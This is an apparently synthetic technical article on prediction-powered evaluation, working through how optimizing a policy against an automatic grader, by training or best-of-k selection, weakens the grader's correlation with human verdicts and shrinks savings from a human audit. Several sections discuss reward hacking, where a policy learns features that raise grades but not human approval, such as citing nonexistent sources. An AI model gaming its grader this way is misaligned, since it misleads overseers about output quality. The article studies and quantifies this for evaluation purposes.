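# How optimizing a model against its automatic grader erodes the savings from prediction-powered evaluation

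## How a small human audit corrects many automatic grades

Prediction-powered evaluation is a statistical method for estimating how often people would approve of an AI model's outputs when human judgement costs much more than automatic judgement. It combines many automatic grades with human verdicts on a small random sample of the same outputs. The automatic grades add precision, and the human verdicts correct the grades' systematic error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presented the general statistical framework behind the method and applied it to datasets ranging from proteomics to census analysis.

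The amount of human labour the method saves depends mostly on how closely the automatic grades correlate with the human verdicts. Developers also use automatic graders to train models and to choose among their outputs, which can change that correlation.

Suppose a team runs a question-answering system and wants to know what share of its answers a person would accept. In reinforcement learning terms, the system is a policy, meaning a source of outputs. The grader, which scores those outputs automatically, is usually either a reward model, which is a network trained on human ratings to produce a score, or a second language model instructed to act as a judge. Let F be the grade an output receives and Y the verdict a person would give it, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The team wants to know the average of Y over everything the policy produces. It can obtain N automatic grades, often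 thousands, and n human verdicts, perhaps a hundred. For the human audit, the team draws n outputs at random, and each one gets both a verdict and a grade.

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the team's choice between an imprecise estimate and a biased one, using synthetic data in which people are known to accept 73.3% of the outputs. The 95% confidence interval from 100 human verdicts runs from 65% to 82%, which is too wide for most decisions. The interval from 5,000 automatic grades is only about two and a half percentage points wide, but it sits around 70% and misses the true value because this grader is a little too harsh.

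### Two estimates of the same share

The human-only estimate ignores the grader:

human-only estimate = average of Y over the n audited outputs

The plain prediction-powered estimate starts from the grades and then repairs them:

plain estimate = average of F over the N graded outputs + average of (Y − F) over the n audited outputs

The second term, the rectifier, adds back the average amount by which the grades fall short of the human verdicts, measured on the outputs that have both.

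Suppose people accept 75 of the team's 100 audited answers, while the grader passes 72 of those 100 and 70% of the 5,000. The human-only estimate is 0.75. The rectifier is 0.75 − 0.72 = 0.03, so the plain estimate is 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73. This is lower than the human-only estimate because the audited answers happened to be slightly better than usual, at least by the grader's measure (72% against 70%), and the formula subtracts that 0.02 difference.

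The plain estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, and the proof takes two lines:

E[average of F over the N outputs] = E[F]

E[rectifier] = E[Y] − E[F]

The grader's average cancels regardless of the grader's accuracy, so the sum is E[Y], the quantity the team wants. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the same argument for opinion polling. Even a grader that tossed a coin for every answer would leave the estimate unbiased, provided that the audit is a random draw from the same policy's outputs and nobody fitted the grader to the audit.

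An offset, meaning an identical error on every output, does not make the corrected estimate less precise. If a grader scored every answer exactly 0.1 below the human verdict, Y − F would always be 0.1, and a few audited answers would determine the rectifier exactly. Errors that vary from one output to the next do reduce precision, because the audit must average over them.

A team that reports the raw grades without the correction gets none of this protection, even when the grader agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many common measures of agreement, this risk was highest at the level that researchers label "almost perfect".

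### What the grades are worth

The plain estimate gives the grades full weight, and nothing requires that. A weight λ turns the two estimates into the ends of a single scale:

estimate(λ) = average of Y in the audit + λ × (average of F over the N outputs − average of F in the audit)

At λ = 0 this is the human-only estimate, and at λ = 1 it is the plain prediction-powered estimate. Both averages in the bracket estimate the same E[F], so the bracket has an expected value of zero and the result is unbiased for every fixed λ. The team can therefore choose λ for precision alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) proposed this in *PPI++* and called it power tuning.

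The best weight follows from the variance. Let σ_Y² be the variance of the human verdicts, σ_F² the variance of the grades and σ_YF their covariance, all over the outputs of one policy, and suppose the N graded outputs are separate from the audit. The large pool then contributes λ²σ_F²/N. The audit contributes the variance of an average of n values of Y − λF, which is (σ_Y² + λ²σ_F² − 2λσ_YF)/n. Adding the two gives

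variance(λ) = σ_Y²/n + λ²σ_F²(1/n + 1/N) − 2λσ_YF/n

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) gives the same expression but leaves the audit's share unexpanded. The first term is the variance of the human-only estimate. The middle term is the noise the grades add, and the last is the reduction in variance, which exists only to the extent that grades and verdicts are positively correlated. If the pool of N outputs includes the audited ones, the formula needs a small correction. Mozer (2026) derives it in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* and finds it negligible when N is much larger than n.

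The expression is a quadratic in λ. Its derivative is zero where λσ_F²(1/n + 1/N) = σ_YF/n, that is, at

λ* = σ_YF / ((1 + n/N) σ_F²)

For a very large pool this is the slope of an ordinary regression of human verdicts on grades. Putting λ* back into the variance, and writing ρ for the Pearson correlation σ_YF/(σ_Yσ_F), leaves

variance(λ*) = (σ_Y²/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

A human-only estimate from m verdicts has variance σ_Y²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size, the number of human verdicts that would have bought the same precision without a grader:

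effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

As N grows, this approaches n/(1 − ρ²). Dividing by n gives the efficiency factor, which is 1 when the grades save nothing. For a very large pool, the table shows this factor, the width of the confidence interval relative to the human-only one, and the audit size that would match the precision of 200 human verdicts alone.

| Correlation ρ | Efficiency factor | Interval width relative to human-only | Audit that matches 200 human verdicts |
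|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 44% | 38 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 60% | 72 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 71% | 102 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 87% | 150 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 95% | 182 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 99.5% | 198 |

Most of the benefit comes at the highest correlations in the table. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 nearly halves the efficiency factor, while a drop from 0.3 to 0.1 barely changes it, because the factor is already close to 1. A correlation of 0.5 is respectable in many fields, but here it saves only a quarter of the human labels. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4 (an efficiency factor of about 1.7), and treats a judge with ρ² below 0.2 (a factor of 1.25) as too poor to use. A team that pays specialist doctors for each verdict might reasonably use a judge below that lower limit, since even a small saving in labels could be worthwhile.

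Adding more automatic grades does not make up for a weak correlation. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, reaches a nearly identical formula by treating the human verdicts as the second stage of a two-stage sample. In her worked example, where ρ² = 0.70, 65 human reviews combined with 2,000 automatic grades match the precision of 200 human reviews alone. An unlimited supply of automatic grades would only reduce the 65 to 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60. The number of automatic grades matters even less with weaker judges. At ρ² = 0.1, matching the precision of 100 human reviews alone takes 95 human reviews with 200 automatic grades and 92 with 400.

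Human disagreement also limits ρ, so when raters disagree enough about individual outputs, even the best possible grader saves few labels. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that the plain estimate reaches the best possible precision when the prediction equals the expected outcome given everything observable about the case. For a pass/fail verdict, that ideal grade is the probability that a randomly chosen rater would approve the output. If 90% of raters would approve each output in one half of a policy's outputs, and 50% would approve each output in the other half, an ideal grader would return exactly 0.9 or 0.5 accordingly. But the variance of the verdicts is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the variance of the ideal grades is only 0.04, so ρ² cannot exceed 0.19 and the efficiency factor cannot exceed 1.24.

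### When using the grader is worse than ignoring it

Without power tuning, a grader can cost precision. Set λ = 1 and let N grow, and the variance becomes (σ_Y² + σ_F² − 2σ_YF)/n. This is below the human-only variance σ_Y²/n only if σ_F² is less than 2σ_YF, a condition that Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, also derive. In terms of the correlation,

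ρ > σ_F / (2σ_Y)

If grades and verdicts have the same spread, the break-even correlation is 0.5. It rises as the grades spread more widely relative to the verdicts, and once σ_F is twice σ_Y, no correlation is high enough to produce any savings.

In the question-answering example, people accept 73.3% of answers and the grader passes 70%. If its grades are pass/fail, σ_Y is 0.44, σ_F is 0.46 and the break-even correlation is about 0.52. If the true correlation were 0.4, the plain estimate from 100 human verdicts and 5,000 grades would be about as precise as one from 79 human verdicts alone, so adding the grades would make the estimate less precise. With the best λ, the same data would give an estimate about as precise as one from 119 human verdicts.

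The simulations in the PPI++ paper show the same pattern. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic drew outcomes from a standard normal distribution and made predictions by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2. They used 10,000 unlabelled cases and audits of various sizes. With the least noise, the tuned and plain intervals were about the same width. With the most noise, the tuned intervals were close to the human-only ones. At the middle noise level, the tuned intervals were clearly narrower than either the plain or the human-only ones. By the formulas, a noise level of 1 gives a correlation of 0.71, at which the plain estimate is exactly as precise as the human-only one. Using the best weight, λ = 0.5, doubles the effective sample size. At a noise level of 2 the correlation is 0.45. The plain estimate then cuts the effective sample size by three quarters, while the tuned estimate,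 with λ = 0.2, raises it by about a quarter.

Tuning corrects for the scale of the grades. A reward model may produce scores between −8 and 12, which at full weight would swamp a verdict of 0 or 1. The weight λ* scales them down, and multiplying every grade by a positive constant does not change ρ. Tuning can also use a grader whose grades tend to run opposite to the human verdicts. For an average, λ may take any value, so a correlation of −0.5 leads to a negative weight and is exactly as useful as +0.5. With such a grader, software that restricts λ to between 0 and 1 loses that gain and falls back on the human-only estimate.

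Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic claim that with the best weight λ, their method is asymptotically at least as precise as human-only inference. For an average, the tuned variance equals the human-only variance minus a term proportional to ρ², which cannot be negative. The qualifier "asymptotically" matters because in practice the team estimates λ from the audit itself, and with few human labels the error in that estimate makes the result less precise. Tuning guarantees that a useless grader does no harm in large samples, but it does not preserve the savings. As ρ goes to zero, the tuned estimate becomes the human-only estimate, and all of its precision has to come from human verdicts.

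### Older versions of the same estimators

Statisticians have used these formulas for about fifty years. Mozer shows that the plain prediction-powered estimate is identical to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman described in 1976. In their setting, a survey office has a rough figure for every unit in a population and an exact measurement for a sample. The λ-weighted version is the generalized regression estimator, with λ as the regression coefficient. Mozer complains that the machine-learning literature has not fully acknowledged this earlier work. That is a fair description of the field, though the 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues says in its related-work section that its estimate of a mean is the difference estimator.

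Lee and Kim explain the difference between the two versions in terms of regression. Both versions fit a small regression of human verdicts on grades within the audit, then apply it to the whole pool. The plain version fits only an intercept, so it can shift the grades up or down. The tuned version also fits a slope, so it can scale the grades as well, even down to zero.

Simulation specialists call this method a control variate. They take an unbiased estimate and add a quantity whose expected value is zero and whose random error partly cancels the estimate's own. Song and colleagues point out that the bracket in the λ-weighted formula is such a quantity.

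Robins and colleagues introduced a closely related method for missing data, augmented inverse probability weighting, in 1994. Applied here, it treats the human verdict on an output as missing unless the output was audited. The estimator uses predictions for every output and corrects them with the audited cases, giving more weight to cases that were less likely to be audited. When every output has the same chance of an audit, the weights are constant, and Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show that for an average the estimator reduces to the choice λ = 1/(1 + n/N). According to *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions make the estimates from all these methods less efficient but do not bias them.

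The recent work mostly broadens where the correction applies, by treating the predictor as a black box and extending the correction from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other targets. *No Free Lunch* (2025) notes that much of the older theory holds only for large samples, a weakness the recent work shares.

### Why the correlation can change with the model

A grader's correlation with human judgement, ρ, depends on both the grader and the policy being graded. It is calculated from σ_Y², σ_F² and σ_YF, which are all averages over the outputs of a particular policy. If the policy changes, all of these quantities may change, even if the grader stays the same.

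Mozer raises the same concern about trials in education. If a writing curriculum produces more structured essays, a language model may score those essays more or less reliably than the others. The curriculum's designers did not intend this effect. Training a policy against a grader is far more targeted, because it changes the outputs specifically in the direction that raises F.

The effect on ρ then depends on how the grades rise. If human approval of each output rises along with its grade, the correlation may hold. If every grade rises by the same amount while the human verdicts stay the same, the rectifier removes the offset without extra human labels. The correlation falls when the policy finds features that raise the grades of some outputs but not human approval of them, or when nearly all outputs get top grades and the grades no longer separate good answers from bad.

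Suppose a team chose to collect 100 human verdicts when ρ was 0.8 and the pool of automatic grades was very large. Its audit was as precise as about 278 human verdicts alone. If optimization lowers ρ to 0.5, the same audit is only as precise as about 133, and the team would need about 208 verdicts to regain the original precision. The team cannot detect the drop from the automatic grades alone, because ρ describes how grades relate to human verdicts, and measuring it for the new policy requires new verdicts.

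## A pass/fail grader at three stages of optimization

An example with invented numbers shows how the savings shrink. Some of the numbers are close to those of several real judges. The question-answering team trains its policy against a pass/fail grader and audits the policy before training, midway through it and late in it. Let b be the share of outputs that people approve, p the chance that the grader passes an output that people approve (its sensitivity), and q the chance that it fails an output that people reject (its specificity).

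Before training, b is 0.60, and the grader passes 90% of the good answers and catches 90% of the bad ones (p = q = 0.90). Midway, b has risen to 0.70, so training has improved the policy somewhat. But the policy's bad answers now have many of the features that the grader rewards. The grader passes 98% of the good answers and catches only 30% of the bad ones (p = 0.98, q = 0.30). Late in training, b is still 0.70, while p is 0.99 and q is 0.05.

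| Out of 1,000 outputs | Before | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approve, grader passes | 540 | 686 | 693 |
| People approve, grader fails | 60 | 14 | 7 |
| People reject, grader passes | 40 | 210 | 285 |
| People reject, grader fails | 360 | 90 | 15 |

Everything else follows from these counts. The grader's own pass rate is g = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q). The variance of the human verdicts is b(1 − b) and the variance of the grades is g(1 − g). The covariance is the share of outputs that both people and grader pass, minus the product of the two pass rates:

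covariance = bp − bg = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)

The last factor is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. In the example, it falls from 0.80 to 0.28 to 0.04 across the three stages. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J as a check on any judge.

At the midway stage, g = 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.896. The covariance is 0.21 × 0.28 = 0.0588, and the variance of the grades is 0.896 × 0.104 = 0.0932, so the correlation is 0.0588/√(0.21 × 0.0932) = 0.42. With a very large pool of grades, the best weight λ* is 0.0588/0.0932 = 0.63, and the variance of Y − F is 0.21 + 0.0932 − 2 × 0.0588 = 0.186. The same steps give the other two columns.

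| | Before | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pass rate | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Grader's pass rate | 58% | 90% | 98% |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 78% | 71% |
| Variance of human verdicts | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Variance of grades | 0.244 | 0.093 | 0.022 |
| Covariance | 0.192 | 0.059 | 0.008 |
| Correlation ρ | 0.794 | 0.420 | 0.125 |
| Best weight λ* | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Variance of Y − F | 0.100 | 0.186 | 0.215 |
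| Efficiency factor, plain estimate | 2.41 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Efficiency factor, tuned estimate | 2.71 | 1.21 | 1.02 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from the fall in q, not the rise in human approval. If b had gone from 0.60 to 0.70 while p and q stayed at 0.90, the tuned efficiency factor would still be 2.5.

### Plain and tuned estimates as the grader fails

The precision of the plain estimate depends on the variance of Y − F, because the rectifier is an average of those differences. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write this variance for pass/fail grades in a form that is easy to read off the counts:

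variance of Y − F = disagreement rate − (b − g)²

The square of Y − F is 1 when the grader and the human disagree and 0 otherwise, so its average is the disagreement rate. Subtracting the squared gap removes the effect of the grader's average error, which the rectifier corrects anyway. Late in training the gap is large, with the grader passing 98% and people approving 70%, and the formula gives a variance of 0.292 − 0.278² = 0.215.

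That is more than double the starting value and slightly above 0.21, the variance of the human verdicts alone, so the plain estimate is now slightly less precise than using no grader. An audit of 200 outputs was once as precise as 482 human verdicts alone, but it is now as precise as 196.

With the best weight, the same audit is as precise as 541 human verdicts alone before training, 243 midway and 203 late. The 95% confidence interval widens from ±4.1 percentage points to ±5.8 and then ±6.3. At the late stage, 200 human verdicts without the grader would give ±6.4. Most of the loss in precision has occurred by the midway audit, when the grader still catches almost a third of the bad answers.

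A better statistical method cannot recover the lost savings from the same grades. Chen and colleagues prove that for pass/fail grades, the optimally tuned estimate already has, in large samples, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve from this kind of data. A team at the late stage therefore needs a more informative grade or more human verdicts.

An older correction does much worse. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from epidemiology, estimates p and q from the audit and then solves the equation for g to find b:

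b = (g + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen estimate divides by J, so a smaller J magnifies any noise in the estimates of p and q. For a very large pool, the variance formula of Chen and colleagues gives this estimate, with the 200-output audit, the precision of 341 human verdicts before training, 43 midway and 3 late. Each figure is 200 below its counterpart for the tuned estimate. With a pool this large, the tuned estimate is as precise as the best weighted average of the human-only and Rogan–Gladen estimates, so it keeps the precision of the 200 human verdicts when the grader stops being informative.

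### Uninformative grades with and without spread

The plain estimate loses so little at the late stage because the grades now barely vary and so add little noise. The grader passes 978 outputs in every 1,000, and the variance of its grades has dropped from 0.244 to 0.022. If it passed everything, Y − F would vary exactly as much as Y, and the plain estimate would be identical to the human-only one. The raw grades would still be worthless, because a judge that calls every response correct gives a score of 100% whatever the true accuracy, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out.

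An equally uninformative grader can still give verdicts that vary a lot. Suppose p and q were both 0.52 at the late stage. J would again be 0.04, but this grader would pass about half of the outputs, almost at random. The variance of Y − F would be 0.443, and the plain estimate from 200 audited outputs would be only as precise as one from 95 human verdicts alone. The tuned estimate would still be as precise as one from 200.

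Real judges can fail in this second way. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. On 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, it agreed with the person in 70% of the cases where the person preferred Claude and 44% of the cases where the person preferred Qwen. People preferred Claude 45% of the time. With these figures, the formulas above give a tuned efficiency factor of 1.02, the same as in the late stage of the example, and a plain factor of 0.60. Both factors are rough because the two agreement rates come from a 10% sample of about 49 comparisons. Across all three pairs of models and both judges tested, the tuned 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide and the plain ones 35 to 44.

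The weight λ* is a poor measure of how much a grader saves. As J goes to zero, the tuned estimate falls back smoothly on the human verdicts. Fiedler attributes this to λ* also going to zero, but that happens only if the grader's pass rate stays well away from 0% and 100%. λ* is 0.03 for the coin-like grader but 0.39 for the late-stage grader, which has the same J, because the variance of the late-stage grades, in the denominator, has shrunk along with the covariance.

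For pass/fail grades and a very large pool, λ* equals the human approval rate among outputs the grader passes minus the rate among outputs it fails. At the late stage those rates are 71% and 32%, so λ* is 0.39. The grader's rejections are still informative, since people also reject 15 of the 22 outputs it fails in every 1,000, but there are too few of them to help. A team should therefore judge the grader's usefulness by ρ² rather than by the weight. An audit of 200 would also contain only four or five outputs that the grader failed, which is very little data for estimating the weight.

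### High agreement with almost no savings

At the late stage, the grader and the human auditors still agree on 71% of outputs. The auditors approve 70% of outputs, so a grader that passed everything would agree with them only one percentage point less often.

An agreement rate above 90% can be just as uninformative when people approve nearly everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. They compared the judgements with human labels for feedback from six of the models that wrote it. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

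A judge at exactly 96% and 25% on that data would agree with people on 91% of the items, slightly more often than the constructed grader did before training. Yet its correlation with the human labels would be only 0.24, and its tuned efficiency factor would be 1.06, compared with 2.7 for the constructed grader. With the plain estimate the factor would be 0.75, so using the judge would be worse than ignoring it.

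Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge in that experiment. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, for an agreement rate of about 82%. Its tuned efficiency factor would be 1.07. The first judge's agreement rate is nine points higher, but the savings from the two judges are practically identical.

### How realistic the fall in q is

Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested had a high p and a low q, like the constructed grader from the midway stage on, even though nobody had trained the feedback writers against them. A low q therefore does not by itself show that optimization occurred. The example depends on q falling as the policy changes, and the evidence for that is less direct.

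In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler compared judges on two models' answers to the same multiple-choice biology questions, using the answer key in place of human verdicts. One judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen 2.5 7B's correct responses and rejected 39.5% of its incorrect ones, which is close to the midway stage. For Gemma 3 12B, it accepted 74.6% of the correct responses and rejected 34.8% of the incorrect ones. J was therefore 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Jain and colleagues propose a correction that assumes p and q stay roughly constant across models, but that assumption fails badly on these questions.

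A stronger policy can also be harder to grade. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier without reference answers whose q fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers became stronger. Better models may write more convincing wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on a fixed set of outputs understate how often a trained policy produces errors it can exploit, but they say that no study has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

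Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) come close to such a measurement in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and science questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger AI judges unanimously rejected. With a weak grader on medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% over training. With a strong grader it stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend, so the decline in the constructed example is not inevitable. The share differs from q because it covers only what the grader newly credits and leaves out the bad outputs it catches. The AI panel's verdicts are also only a proxy for human ones.

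### Inflated scores that cost nothing

In the constructed example, the grader's pass rate climbs from 58% to 98% while human approval rises by only ten points. Inflation alone does not explain the lost savings, because raising every grade by the same amount would only add an offset and leave the savings unchanged.

Suppose a policy has five equally likely outputs, and people and the grader both score them out of 10. The last two columns show two ways the grader's average score could rise by two points while the human scores stay the same.

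| Output | Human score | Original grade | Even inflation | Uneven inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| E | 9 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Variance of Y − F | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Efficiency factor | | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The human scores have a variance of 4. Each original grade either matches the human score or differs from it by one point in either direction, and Y − F has a variance of 0.8. The efficiency factor is therefore 5, meaning that each human score gives as much precision as five would without the grader. Adding two points to every grade moves the average of Y − F from 0 to −2 but leaves its variance at 0.8, so the efficiency factor is still 5.

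With uneven inflation, the average grade is also 8 and the average of Y − F is also −2. But the weakest outputs have gained four points and the strongest none, so every output gets the same grade and the grader is now useless. Since the averages match, the team has to look at how much Y − F varies across the audit to tell the two cases apart.

Pass/fail grades cannot all rise by the same amount, because nothing can score higher than a pass. They can only inflate by turning fails into passes, so their spread disappears as the pass rate nears 100%. The harm may therefore come from the threshold. If the grader in the table passes every output it scores at 6 or more, it originally fails outputs A and B. After the even inflation it passes all five, so its pass/fail grades contain no information, even though the underlying scores are still as useful as before. A team whose grader seems to have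 collapsed should check whether it still has those scores and, if so, use them in the estimate.

Bounded scores have a milder version of the same problem. If the even inflation continued for another two points on a scale that stops at 10, the grades would be 8, 8, 10, 10 and 10. The best weight would give an efficiency factor of 3 instead of 5.

In practice, an optimized policy is likely to inflate some kinds of output more than others. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues simulated a version of this in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They split the cases into two equal groups and generated each grade as the true outcome plus a fixed bias for the group plus random noise. When the biases differed between the groups, even the tuned estimate was barely more precise than human labels alone. Correcting each group separately restored the savings, because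 a bias that is constant within a group cancels out of that group's estimate. The same remedy could work for an optimized policy if the team can identify which outputs have the inflated feature, such as unusual length, and audits enough outputs with and without it.

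## Picking the best of many samples by the grader's score

A team can optimize against a grader without training anything. For each question, the system draws k answers, the grader scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Most papers call this best-of-n sampling, but here n is the audit size. The optimized policy is the whole procedure, including the selection, so the human audit has to sample from the selected answers, not the raw draws.

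The effect of best-of-k selection on the grades follows from basic probability, whereas the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the details of the training run. Selection is also an efficient way to optimize. By the grader's ranking, the best of k draws beats a fresh draw with probability k/(k + 1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compares this win rate with the highest that any policy could achieve at the same KL divergence from the original policy. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The gap between the two win rates is largest at k = 2, where it is less than one percentage point.

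### When grader error is independent of quality

Suppose people give each answer a continuous score Y, and the grade is F = Y + E, where E is the grader's error. Let Y and E be independent standard normal variables. Before selection, the grades have variance 2 and covariance 1 with the human scores, so ρ is 0.71 and the tuned efficiency factor is 2.

To find the effect of selection, split the human score into a part that the grade predicts and a remainder:

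Y = F/2 + R, where R = (Y − E)/2

The remainder R has a variance of 1/2 and is independent of F. Selection depends only on F, so it leaves R alone. The selected grade is √2 times the largest of k standard normal values. Writing v for the variance of that maximum, the quantities after selection are

variance of F = 2v

variance of Y = 2v/4 + 1/2 = (1 + v)/2

covariance = 2v/2 = v

ρ² = v² / (2v × (1 + v)/2) = v/(1 + v)

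efficiency factor = 1/(1 − ρ²) = 1 + v

| Draws k | v | Average grade | Average human score | Variance of human scores | Correlation ρ | Efficiency factor, tuned estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.49 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| 64 | 0.20 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.20 |
| 256 | 0.15 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 1.15 |

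The savings shrink quickly, but the team's estimate does not get worse. With a very large pool of grades, the variance of the tuned estimate is (1 + v)/2 × 1/(1 + v) × 1/n, which is 0.5/n at every k. An audit of 200 answers gives a 95% confidence interval of ±0.10 at both k = 1 and k = 256, while the human-only interval narrows from ±0.14 to ±0.11. The savings shrink because the selected answers differ less in quality as k grows, so the human-only estimate becomes almost as precise as the tuned one.

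Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. Entrance exam scores, for example, correlate less strongly with later grades among admitted students than they would among all applicants, because the admitted students' exam scores are more alike.

In this model, the plain estimate is only as precise as the human-only one at every k. The variance of Y − F is the variance of E, and selection leaves Y and E with equal variances because they play identical roles in F. The best weight is v/(2v) = 1/2 at every k.

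*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses the same model under the name "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Under this model, the expected human score rises with the grade at a rate equal to the variance of Y divided by the combined variance of Y and E. Here that rate is one half, so the expected human score rises by half of any increase in the average grade, and more selection always helps, if only slightly. In the paper's experiments, however, the true score eventually fell as the grade kept rising, so independent, well-behaved error cannot be the full explanation.

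### Selection within prompts, evaluation across them

The model treats all answers as draws from one distribution. In practice, selection compares answers to the same prompt, while the audit covers many prompts, some much harder than others.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The overall correlation was 0.47, but among responses to the same prompt it was only 0.27. Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave the same score to both responses in two thirds of the pairs it could have ranked.

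A weak correlation within prompts is bad for selection, but it matters less for evaluation. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts, and selecting among responses to the same prompt cannot remove that variance. With both sets of scores scaled to a variance of 1, differences between responses to the same prompt contribute only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, of the total covariance of 0.47.

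If the variation within prompts followed the normal model above, picking the best of four would roughly halve both that 0.06 and the judge's within-prompt variance of 0.26. The overall correlation would be about 0.44/√(0.87 × 0.99) = 0.47, the same as before, and the efficiency factor would stay near 1.3. This calculation is rough because it ignores the ties and the fact that the responses came from several policies. It suggests that restriction of range has little effect on the efficiency factor when most of the variation lies between prompts.

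### A rare flaw that the grader rewards

Selection does more damage when the grader overrates particular kinds of bad answers. Suppose 1% of answers have a flaw, such as a confident citation of a nonexistent source, that raises the grader's score by 2 points and lowers the human score by 2.

To isolate the effect of the flaw, let all other answers to the same question be equally good and receive the same grade. A flawed answer then wins whenever at least one of the k draws has the flaw, which happens with probability

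s = 1 − 0.99^k

Human scores still vary across questions. Without the flaw, they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the grade equals the human score plus an independent error with a variance of 0.25. The tuned efficiency factor would then be 5.

The flaw moves Y − F by 4 points, so it adds 4² × s(1 − s) to the variance of Y − F. It adds 4s(1 − s) to the variance of Y and to the variance of F. It subtracts the same amount from their covariance, because it pushes the two scores in opposite directions:

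variance of Y − F = 0.25 + 16s(1 − s)

variance of Y = 1 + 4s(1 − s)

variance of F = 1.25 + 4s(1 − s)

covariance = 1 − 4s(1 − s)

| Draws k | Flawed share s | Average human score | Variance of Y − F | Correlation ρ | Efficiency factor, plain estimate | Efficiency factor, tuned estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 2.55 | 3.21 |
| 4 | 4% | −0.08 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 1.81 |
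| 16 | 15% | −0.30 | 2.27 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 1.10 |
| 64 | 47% | −0.95 | 4.24 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 92% | −1.85 | 1.38 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.36 |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | −2.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 3.99 | 4.99 |

The variance of Y − F rises tenfold and then falls back as k grows. s(1 − s) is largest when half of the selected answers have the flaw, at about k = 69. By k = 1,024 nearly every answer has it, so it acts as a nearly constant offset of 4 points. The grader's scores again separate the questions that the system handles well from those it handles badly, so the savings are highest when the policy is at its worst.

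Between those extremes, the team loses precision. At k = 64, the tuned estimate would need about 1,230 audited answers to be as precise as it was with 200 at k = 1, because the human scores vary almost twice as much and the grades no longer explain any of that variation.

The correlation is almost exactly zero at k = 64 because of the numbers chosen here. A more serious flaw would make the correlation negative around the midpoint, since high grades would then mostly indicate flawed answers. A tuned estimate could exploit this by using a negative weight, but the plain estimate would do even worse than in the table.

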